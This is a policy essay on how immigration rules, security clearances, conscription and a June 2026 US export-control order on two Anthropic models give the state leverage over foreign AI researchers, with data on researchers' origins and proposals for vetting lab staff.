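# Immigration status, security clearances and conscription as state leverage over AI researchers

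## Who the researchers are and what a state can do to them

Immigration control, security clearances and conscription give a government power over individual people. An employer can hire lawyers and file petitions, but only the government can extend a visa, grant access to classified information or excuse someone from military service. These powers matter for artificial intelligence because a fairly small number of specialists design the most capable models, many of those specialists came to the United States from abroad, and governments increasingly treat their work as a matter of national security. Companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called frontier labs.

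At least one lab lists this danger among its business risks. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed in October 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, told investors that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", as Rahman reported in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (2026). Earlier that year the company had sued the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Companies list remote risks in prospectuses out of legal caution, so the warning isn't evidence that any official had planned such actions. But Anthropic listed it separately from the more ordinary risk that tighter immigration rules would make hiring harder. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the passage on hiring in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful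 to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (2026).

### How many of them are foreign

Frontier labs do not publish the nationality or visa status of their research staff, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out. Outsiders have produced estimates, but these measure different things.

The most often cited figure is that 70 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions are foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, published in 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET listed the top 100 AI researchers at American institutions between 2010 and 2021 by number of papers, by citations, and by h-index, which combines the two. The three lists overlap and contain 217 people. Using CVs, LinkedIn profiles and biographies, CSET classed at least 152 of them as foreign-born or foreign-educated, including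 50 from China and 14 from India. Just Security dates the finding to July 2023, but CSET's data on where people worked end in September 2022.

The test was loose. Researchers counted as foreign if they were born abroad, went to high school abroad or held any foreign degree, so on that wording an American with an Oxford doctorate would count. The sample also differs from the staff of a frontier lab. About 74 percent of the 217 worked mainly at universities in those years, most were over 45, and CSET thinks most of the foreign group probably arrived before 2010. The list ranked by citations is the closest to industry, since 61 of its 100 researchers worked for companies. Its foreign share is hardly different, at 69 percent.

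Another series of estimates starts from conference papers. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, samples authors at NeurIPS, one of the most selective conferences in the field, and uses the country of a person's first degree as a proxy for origin. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that 31 percent of the sampled researchers working in the United States in 2019 had a first degree from an American university and 27 percent from a Chinese one. By 2022 the Chinese group was slightly larger, at 38 percent to 37, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. A little over 60 percent of these US-based researchers had therefore taken their first degree outside the United States, which is not far from CSET's figure, though the method is quite different.

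In September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* extended the series to NeurIPS 2025, with a sample of more than 10,000 authors. The share working in the United States had fallen from 46 percent in 2022 to 34 percent, while the share working in China had risen from 27 percent to 41 percent. But among those working in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose another 4 percentage points.

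None of this measures how many researchers need a visa. A researcher who finished a first degree in Beijing in 2005 and a doctorate in Pittsburgh in 2011, then became a US citizen in 2021, is Chinese in MacroPolo's data and foreign in CSET's, but she has no visa for an official to cancel. An Indian citizen who came at 18 to study at Berkeley counts as American in the NeurIPS series but may still be on a temporary visa at 35. MacroPolo calls 42 percent of its 2022 sample "foreign nationals" working outside their home country, although it recorded their degrees, not their citizenship. Researchers who stay a long time also tend to change status. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 and found 87 of them still there six years later, 41 in companies. Many presumably have green cards or US citizenship by now, though Sheehan and Zhuang did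 not check.

Estimates based on visas give much smaller numbers. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, estimates that holders of the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, make up 4.3 percent of the American AI workforce. EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* models this figure by applying the share of approved job applications with an AI-related title to the 85,000 visas available under the annual cap, and assuming that everyone stays for six years. The estimate excludes recent students, holders of other visas, and university researchers, who are not subject to the cap. It also covers the whole AI workforce, perhaps 50,000 to 200,000 jobs, most of which are unrelated to frontier research.

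The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of the new H-1B positions the Labor Department certified for Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025 were in occupations connected to AI. This does not conflict with EIG's figure, because it measures the share of visa jobs that involve AI, while EIG's measures the share of AI jobs that visa holders fill. It also relies on a broad definition of AI. Software developers alone made up 60 percent of the certifications, so the category must include a lot of ordinary programming.

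There is little public data on the labs themselves. Rahman found 219 approved H-1B beneficiaries at Anthropic in government data for fiscal years 2021 to 2026, but some of them may since have left or become permanent residents. Business Today (2026), relaying an analysis by Business Insider, reports that Anthropic's certified H-1B applications rose from 10 in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 to 59 a year later, and OpenAI's from 20 to 63. Fortune (2026) found much the same rise in its own analysis. A certified application is an early step in hiring and does not always lead to a visa, so these figures show that applications are rising but reveal little about how many visa holders the labs employ. Nobody outside the labs knows whether a tenth or a third of their researchers are on temporary visas.

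The share of researchers who come from abroad may matter less than who they are. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) reports that six of the eight people who wrote the paper introducing the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, came from outside the United States, as did a majority of OpenAI's nine founding researchers. In groups this small, a government's power over two or three people could matter.

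### What each status depends on

American law distinguishes a visa from immigration status. A visa is a document, issued by a US consulate abroad, that lets the holder travel to the border and ask to enter. Status is permission to stay, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) administers it. A researcher whose visa has expired can go on living and working in the country while their status is valid, but needs a new visa to return after a trip abroad. *Strengthening America’s AI Workforce* (Institute for Progress, 2025) reports that AI researchers on temporary visas who travel abroad can wait months for a renewal before they return to work. A trial that let some of them renew inside the country ended in April 2024. A researcher whose visa is revoked while they are in the country is not automatically deported, but can become liable to removal, the legal term for deportation.

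Most foreign researchers move through a sequence of statuses, which Arnold, Heston and colleagues (2019) set out in *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*. A student arrives on an F-1 visa and after graduating may work for a year, or for three in a scientific or technical field, under Optional Practical Training (OPT). During that time an employer can enter the graduate in the annual H-1B lottery, so three years of OPT allow up to three attempts. H-1B status lasts three years and is renewable once, with further extensions for people waiting for permanent residence. The O-1, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no lottery or cap, but the standard is high, and the 2019 study put the number of new O-1 holders with serious AI skills at a few hundred a year. Permanent residence, the "green card", comes next, and citizenship usually at least five years later.

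| Status | What it depends on | Who can end it | Time then left |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 student with work permission (OPT) | A recent degree and a job related to it | The school or DHS | 90 days of unemployment in total, 150 with the three-year version; none after a violation |
| H-1B | One employer's petition for one job | The employer, by dismissal; DHS, by revoking its approval | Up to 60 days, at DHS's discretion |
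| O-1 | Proof of extraordinary ability and a petition from an employer or agent | As for H-1B | As for H-1B |
| Permanent resident | Living in the US and staying clear of the grounds for removal listed in statute | An immigration judge, on charges that DHS brings | No deadline tied to a job; status lasts until a removal order is final |
| Naturalised citizen | A lawful naturalisation | A federal court, if the government proves fraud or illegality in obtaining it | Usually a return to permanent residence; removal needs a separate case |
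| Citizen by birth | Birth in the US, or in many cases to an American parent | Nobody, without the person's consent | Not applicable |

The biggest difference between neighboring rows of the table is between the O-1 and the green card. Researchers on an O-1, or on any status listed above it, have a limited time to find another way to stay if they lose their job. From the green card down, the government has to prove something about the person before a judge, although immigration judges are Justice Department employees and only the later appeals reach an independent court.

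The 60-day grace period dates from 2017, and DHS can already shorten or refuse it in a particular case, as Prokerala's *US proposes end to H-1B job-loss grace* (2026) explains. In September 2026 the department proposed to abolish it for both H-1B and O-1 holders. NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026) reproduces the official reasoning, which is that the change would restore "a direct relationship" between a worker's status and the specific job. Some workers would then be removable as soon as they stopped working for their sponsor, according to de Guzman (2026), in *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas*. The proposal had not been made final when public comments closed on 10 November 2026. If it becomes law, a dismissal will have almost the same effect as a revocation, and an official who wants a particular researcher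 gone will need only to persuade the employer.

Until 2026 most foreign students could stay in the US for as long as their course took. In July DHS finalised a rule that limits them to four years unless the government approves an extension, as ABC News' *Trump administration caps how long international students can stay in the US* (2026) reports. Doctorates normally take longer than four years, so most foreign doctoral students will have to ask the government for an extension at least once before they finish.

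How long a person stays in one of the table's exposed categories depends heavily on nationality. Congress limits the share of green cards that can go to people from any one country, and Wang and Turner Lee (2025), in *Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership*, estimate that 400,000 Indian applicants are unlikely to receive one in their lifetimes. CSET found that in one common category, Indians whose applications came up for review in November 2022 had waited at least 11 years, and Chinese applicants about four. An H-1B holder in the queue can move to a new employer that files its own petition, but the new employer usually has to redo much of the green-card paperwork. CSET therefore slightly overstates the restriction when it says that people in the queue cannot change jobs or take a promotion. The government can also close the queue to a company's staff. Rahman reports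 that it has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology firms from the programme that issues labour certifications, which many employment-based green cards require.

Citizenship removes the threat of deportation, but the state keeps other powers over a person, including conscription. In the United States, male citizens and permanent residents aged 18 to 25 must register for a possible draft, while men on valid temporary visas are exempt. The country has drafted nobody since 1973, so the exposure is theoretical for now. A country that does conscript, such as South Korea, can also offer deferment, which officially postpones a person's service or exempts them from it, often because of their job. The state grants deferments at its discretion and can usually revoke them.

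### Security clearances

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a certain level, which in the United States is confidential, secret or top secret. People cannot apply on their own and must be sponsored by a government agency or a company with classified work. Investigators then examine the candidate's finances, travel, relatives and past conduct, and an official weighs their findings against the SEAD-4 guidelines. Just Security highlights foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability among the factors. Even with a clearance, a person may see only the classified information they need for their job.

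Only US citizens can ordinarily hold a security clearance. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, excludes even permanent residents, however long they have lived in the country. This is partly because foreign citizens owe duties to another government, which may be able to put pressure on them through their passports or their families at home. It is also because American investigators cannot easily check someone's past in a country whose authorities will not help them. As a narrow exception, an agency may give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a particular project, provided that investigators can cover the previous ten years of the person's life and that the material is of a level the United States would release to the person's own country. The last condition rules out almost all classified material for a Chinese national. Naturalised citizens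 are fully eligible, although relatives abroad can count against them.

Most work at a frontier lab has never required a security clearance, and a clearance gives the state leverage only to the extent that a job requires one. More jobs could require one as labs take on more classified work. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the forms of help, as Just Security notes. Such vetting falls short of a clearance, but it gives officials a say in who works on what inside a private company.

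Export law, unlike immigration and clearance rules, treats permanent residents like citizens. Releasing controlled technology to a "foreign person" inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, but permanent residents are not foreign persons. This rule was the basis for a two-week ban in June 2026 on foreign access to two Anthropic models. A Chinese citizen with a green card can therefore handle export-controlled technology on the same terms as an American, but cannot hold an ordinary clearance and can still face deportation. After naturalisation, the same researcher is eligible for a clearance and no longer faces deportation.

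### What counts as a hold

A state has leverage over someone when it can impose or lift a serious hardship and can use that power to change what the person does. A state can have leverage without using it. For example, a researcher who doesn't sign an open letter because her green-card application is pending has responded to the state's leverage, even if no official has ever heard of her.

States can use these powers to stop a person working, to make a person work, or to make a person speak or keep silent. Stopping work is simplest, because the state can do it without the researcher's cooperation, by barring access, withdrawing a clearance or deporting the researcher. Making someone work is harder. An official can see whether a conscript has turned up at the laboratory but not whether he is trying, and in research a lack of effort may take months to show. A state that wants real work will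 usually do better with a benefit it can withdraw, such as a deferment that lasts only as long as the job does.

To make researchers speak or keep quiet, a state relies on a threat it has not yet carried out. Someone who has already lost a visa and gone home has less reason to keep quiet than someone who fears losing one, unless the person who left hopes to return or still has relatives or property within the state's reach. Threatening deportation therefore serves this purpose better than carrying it out. This also makes the practice hard to document, because a successful threat produces no deportation order and often no complaint.

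The cases run from 1942 to 2026 and differ in almost every respect. Four questions make them comparable:

1. To whom is the order addressed?
2. Who can contest it?
3. Can the employer shield the person?
4. What does using it cost the state?

It matters whom an order is imposed on, because an order imposed on one party can hurt another. In September 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on certain H-1B petitions. Employers pay the fee, and a rich lab can afford it, so it gives the state little leverage over a researcher the lab badly wants. Abolishing the grace period of up to 60 days that H-1B workers have after their employment ends would affect the worker directly, and the employer could not pay to restore it.

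That often, but not always, determines who can contest a measure. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the fee in June 2026, contradicting an earlier ruling by another judge; the government has appealed, and court orders still block collection, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Companies and trade associations have the money for years of litigation and can keep operating in the meantime. A person with 60 days to find a new sponsor may win too late for it to matter. A court that can overrule the government also helps the researcher more than an appeal to the agency that made the decision.

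An employer can protect a researcher by keeping them on the payroll so that the 60-day grace period after employment ends never starts, paying for lawyers, trying for an O-1 visa when the H-1B lottery fails, or moving them to an office abroad. None of these restores a clearance or cancels a call-up. An employer whose petition keeps a researcher in the country also has leverage over them. Resigning in protest would start the same 60-day period, as would being fired for speaking against the employer.

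The loss to the state is the hardest of the four to measure, since much of it consists of people who never come. Kraus cites a survey of international students who planned to finish a doctorate and stay in the United States. Under a four-year limit on stays, 18 percent would "definitely" not have chosen the country, and another 31 percent "probably" not. Answers to a hypothetical question overstate what people do, but actual migration has moved in the same direction. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) counts 89 percent fewer AI researchers and developers moving to the United States than in 2017, with an 80 percent fall in the latest year alone. Carnegie Endowment found that the share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025, which it attributes to tighter American visa rules and better jobs at home. However, Sheehan and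 Zhuang found 87 out of 100 researchers still in America after six years of worsening relations. People who have settled seem to tolerate a lot before they leave, and the loss is mainly among those deciding whether to come.

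## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. For up to 18 days, a researcher's immigration status determined whether they could lawfully work with the best models their employer had released. The order did not cancel any visas or deport anyone.

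Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying system but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive software security work.

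### From a phone call to a shutdown

Mistrust between the company and the government was already high. Besides the quarrel with the Pentagon, *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over who could use the Mythos model, which Anthropic had released in April. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

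On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that the company's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already reported the problem to Anthropic. The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models within 90 minutes.

Officials and the company disagree about how sudden the order was. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign of a national security concern about exporting Fable 5. People quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) said agencies within the Commerce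 Department had tested the model and approved it for launch only days before. Different parts of the government may have told the company different things.

The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. From then on, the company needed a licence to send either model to any destination or release it to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. His stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials told Anthropic separately how the safeguards could be bypassed.

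By 10 pm Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the weakness narrow and argued that other public models could do the same things.

The order makes more sense as a way to get the models offline quickly than as a response to a faulty safeguard. Any method that defeats the safeguard works just as well for an American, and if Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreign users, every American user would have kept access. Helen Toner, who runs the research centre CSET, told The Irish Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's purpose. Officials had just demanded that the models go offline. The president's executive order on AI of 2 June gave them no means to stop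 a release, but export law let them bind a single company by letter within hours. On this reading, the government was not targeting Anthropic's foreign researchers, though nobody at the company could be sure of that at the time.

### The talks and the terms

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. That day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The Anthropic staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Nearly a week after the order, many Anthropic employees still had little idea why the government had imposed it, according to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which relays a New York Times report.

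On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked what evidence he had, who could lift the order and by what criteria, and whether other developers should expect the same. None of the questions concerned the labs' foreign employees. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers.

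Lutnick first eased the order on Friday 26 June, in a second letter that dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, a number given in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and kept the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the rest, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

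Between 26 and 30 June, an Anthropic engineer on an H-1B visa could lawfully use Mythos 5 but still needed a licence for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. Officials who regarded the company's foreign staff as the danger would be unlikely to have restored their access to the less guarded model first.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to the letter cited in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day.

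Anthropic published what it had offered. It had trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. For future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government evaluators earlier access to the models and their safeguards, and assign its own technical staff to work with them. It will also notify officials quickly of serious ways to bypass its safeguards, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. The company says that these commitments combine work it was already doing with new proposals, so not all of them resulted from the order.

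None of Anthropic's published commitments concerns employees, so none requires it to vet its foreign researchers, limit their access or hire fewer of them. There may be unpublished terms, since Lutnick referred on 26 June to commitments on "protocols and standards and releases" without explaining them. But the known terms fit the view that officials wanted more say over model releases.

Officials kept the power to issue another such order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

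### Foreign nationals and foreign persons

Much of the coverage overstated how many of Anthropic's staff the order covered. Anthropic wrote that the order applied to any "foreign national", including employees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, referred to the company's "non-citizen employees", and Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that access was limited to "US nationals". In ordinary English, all three phrases imply that green-card holders were barred.

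Lutnick's letter of 12 June used the legal term "foreign person", which covers everyone except citizens, permanent residents, protected refugees and people granted asylum. An H-1B holder who has lived lawfully in San Francisco for six years is therefore a foreign person, although Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* summarises the term as everyone who is not a citizen or lawful resident.

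Lutnick himself confused matters on 26 June by exempting Anthropic's "foreign national employees". That wording can't have widened the original order, because he was lifting a requirement that had only ever applied to foreign persons. Even lawyers often use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters when someone has to decide which colleagues may open a file.

The order therefore covered staff on temporary visas and staff abroad without American citizenship or permanent residence. Anthropic has not said how many people that is. Rahman's count of 219 approved H-1B beneficiaries gives a rough sense of scale, but it leaves out recent graduates, O-1 holders and staff abroad.

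Green-card quotas, which have nothing to do with security, can also keep an Indian engineer a foreign person for years after a colleague who joined on the same day has stopped being one.

### What foreign staff could and could not do

On paper, the restrictions on affected employees were narrow. Anthropic needed a licence to release either model to them, a requirement that lasted 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5. They kept their jobs, pay and immigration status, and could still use older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. The order named only those two models, so it did not explicitly forbid them to work on a successor, although researchers developing the next model will often need to compare it with the current one.

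Just Security reports that Anthropic's suspension cut off its foreign-person employees along with everyone else. In its two public statements, Anthropic did not say whether American staff kept access inside the company, what foreign staff worked on in the meantime, or whether it applied for licences for individual employees.

The order's effect on Anthropic's researchers depends on the missing detail about American staff. If Anthropic switched the models off internally for everybody, the order disrupted all its researchers alike and nobody had to reveal their status to colleagues. If it locked out only foreign persons, some team members suddenly could not run a system that others were still testing. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) describes engineers shut out of systems they had helped to build, but it summarizes other outlets' reporting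 and does not settle which of the two happened.

### How export law reaches an employee

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The regulations also cover the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. They treat the release as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If an engineer born in Shanghai became a Canadian citizen and then moved to Seattle on an H-1B, giving her controlled source code would count as exporting it to Canada.

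For most technology, whether a licence is needed depends on the destination country. BIS normally sets this out in a published list of controlled items. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have added an entry for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, so Lutnick had no such entry to use in June 2026.

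Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS confidentially notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two grounds he cited. The first is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which permits these letters where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country.

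The word "release" raises a further difficulty. A customer who sends a question to Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone to technology is not a release, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

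The government's best argument for treating a chat as a release is probably distillation. A rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own system on the replies, gaining some of the model's abilities without access to the weights. But Harvard Law Review points out that the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat one.

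All these objections concern customers and help much less with employees who handle a model's weights directly, because access to weights probably is a release of technology, as the Harvard Law Review concedes in a footnote. A court could therefore have struck down the order for hundreds of millions of users but upheld it for the foreign researchers who work with the weights. Their one remaining argument would have been that export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, which Lutnick did not identify.

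Where the law does require a licence, the employer must apply separately for each foreign employee, according to Just Security. The application includes the employee's résumé, which officials examine for the risk that the person will pass the technology on. Officials can attach conditions to their approval, and the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work until they decide.

This burden normally depends on nationality. Licence exceptions let companies release certain controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without applying for a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The government's policy is to refuse licences to share weapons-related technical data with Chinese nationals under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Lutnick's letter made no such distinction, so in June a British researcher on an O-1 visa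 needed a licence just as a Chinese researcher did.

### Proposals to exclude or vet foreign staff

The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration had already discussed barring foreign employees at all American labs from frontier models, and had left the idea out of the 2 June executive order only because the industry objected. How far the proposal got is unclear. Other companies still had reason to think that the letter Anthropic received ten days after that order could affect them too. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told his staff that weekend that OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI.

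About a week before the letter, President Trump issued a more accommodating memorandum that offered AI companies help with personnel vetting. In section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he gave agencies 120 days to form partnerships, but he covered vetting in only four words. He did not specify whether officials would vet Americans as well as foreigners, what they could tell the employer, or whether a researcher could answer an accusation. In another clause, he ordered officials to start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government.

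In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel want to use that offer to keep foreign researchers at work. They model their proposal on the technology control plan, a company's written rules on which staff may access controlled technology and under what conditions. Chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have used such plans for decades. BIS looks for six elements in them: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

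Khawam and Schnabel would change the usual design for frontier labs by having them log what employees type into internal models and what the models output. Recording who opened which existing document, as an aerospace company can do with its drawings, would not be enough, because a model can generate controlled information that nobody had written down before.

The proposal would match vetting to the damage a person could do. For most employees, a check of immigration status and government watch lists would be enough. People who query unreleased models or test models for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking would undergo a review of their contacts abroad. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face something close to a security clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continued checks afterwards.

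This scheme is attractive because nationality alone decides very little. The ITAR provides a precedent. In some settings, it lets a company share military data with foreign employees after screening them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and ongoing business or financial ties.

But that test could still flag nearly every Chinese employee, even though it never mentions nationality. A researcher from Hangzhou who flies home every New Year travels regularly to China and is in continuing contact with Chinese nationals, her parents. If she owns a share of the family flat, she also has financial ties. A colleague from Toronto would have no such trouble. The surest way for the Hangzhou researcher to pass would be to stop visiting her parents. Much would depend on whether the reviewers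 could tell ordinary family life from a relationship with the state.

The middle level of vetting may also cover more people than it appears to. Khawam and Schnabel expect the heavier checks to fall on a small set of roles, but trying out unreleased models is a large part of researchers' work at a frontier lab. A contacts review for everyone who queries such a model would probably cover most of the research staff.

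### California law and government vetting

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where state law limits how an employer may investigate its staff. Under the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that commissions an outside investigator's report must tell the employee in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the employee ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject.

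Khawam and Schnabel see two ways around this. Congress could override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Or the government could do the sensitive part of the vetting itself, keep the intelligence, and give the lab only a recommendation about each person's access.

Either change would make vetting easier, but it would also remove the employee's main protection. The right to a copy lets her discover that the investigator has confused her with someone of the same name. If the government gave only a recommendation, neither she nor her employer could check the reasoning, and a lab that depends on official goodwill would find it hard to ignore the advice. Trump's memorandum includes the standard clause that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. An official who wanted to punish a researcher for criticising a policy would need only to advise against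 her. Nothing suggests that anyone intends this. A right to written reasons and a review by someone outside the agency could reduce the danger, though it would sacrifice some of the secrecy that Lyons wants to preserve.

### The case for keeping foreigners out

The argument for excluding foreign staff altogether has come mostly from officials, in leaks and legal papers, and is less developed than the case for vetting. Its strongest point is that the theft of a model's weights cannot be undone. A company that loses the design for an aircraft part still has the factory and skilled workers needed to make it, but anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips has the whole working model. Vetters would have to judge every person with access correctly, and logs of what people typed may reveal a theft only after it has succeeded.

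Vetting can also establish that a researcher has had no dealings with a foreign intelligence service, but it cannot rule out that officials in her home country will visit her brother next year. The rule that reserves security clearances for citizens rests partly on this worry, and the Pentagon raised a similar one about Anthropic's foreign workforce in a court filing in March 2026. Suspicion of Chinese access may also have contributed to the June order, as the title of Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* suggests, although an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised the subject in its talks with the company about the order.

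These are serious reasons for caution about people over whom Beijing has some power, but they do little to justify where the June order drew the line. The order exempted Chinese citizens with green cards, whose relatives are no safer from pressure than anyone else's, yet it barred Canadians and Britons. Restricting access to US citizens would address the concern more directly, but it would exclude many more researchers, and some naturalised Americans also have family in China.

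Exclusion could also send expertise to the country it is meant to deny. Kahn reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go home, though Marcus offered no figures. Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that most Chinese-origin researchers stayed is evidence against a quick exodus, but those researchers could still do the work they had come for, while researchers who can no longer use the best models have lost one of the main reasons to put up with waiting for a visa.

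The two camps partly agree about Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel accept that labs may have to keep some Chinese employees away from tests designed to draw out weapons-related information, since labs are unlikely to get a licence. They disagree with those who favour exclusion about whether ordinary use of a frontier model is sensitive in the same way. If models become able to produce dangerous technical knowledge during routine work, it will be harder to argue that only a few jobs need protecting.

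### An order to the company that sorted its staff

Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic, which would have faced the penalties for disobeying it. But which employees the order covered depended on their immigration status, and Anthropic could not change that because only the government can grant permanent residence.

The employees had no part in the proceedings either. Anthropic had daily access to senior officials, and a customer went to court, but a foreign researcher received no notice or hearing. It was up to her employer to apply for a licence. She could not dispute that she was a risk, because nobody had accused her of anything.

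Anthropic could still protect its foreign employees' immigration status by keeping them on the payroll, but that becomes harder the longer a ban lasts. A company can find other work for a specialist for 18 days, but after a year it may have no use for her. If it lets her go, she has at most 60 days to find another sponsor. A long export ban could therefore lead to her leaving the country without any immigration official having made a decision about her.

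The order caused problems for the government mainly because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. American companies lost a tool for defending their networks and allied governments complained about their dependence on Washington, while the Pentagon and other agencies were themselves still using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to officials and executives quoted in The Irish Times. These problems gave officials reasons to settle quickly. A ban that affected only foreigners would have created much less pressure. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider controls that establish their users' nationality. With such controls, a lab could obey another order like this one without shutting down, and its foreign researchers could remain locked out for far longer than 18 days while its American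 customers kept their access.

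## Visa revocation and deportation in the United States since 2025

The June 2026 order did not affect the visas of Anthropic's employees, but the State Department can revoke them. Between January 2025 and October 2026, it revoked more than 300,000 visas of all kinds. Most of the holders had nothing to do with research, and officials gave crime as the main reason. But in a few cases officials acted against people for what they had written or said, and those people had few legal ways to object.

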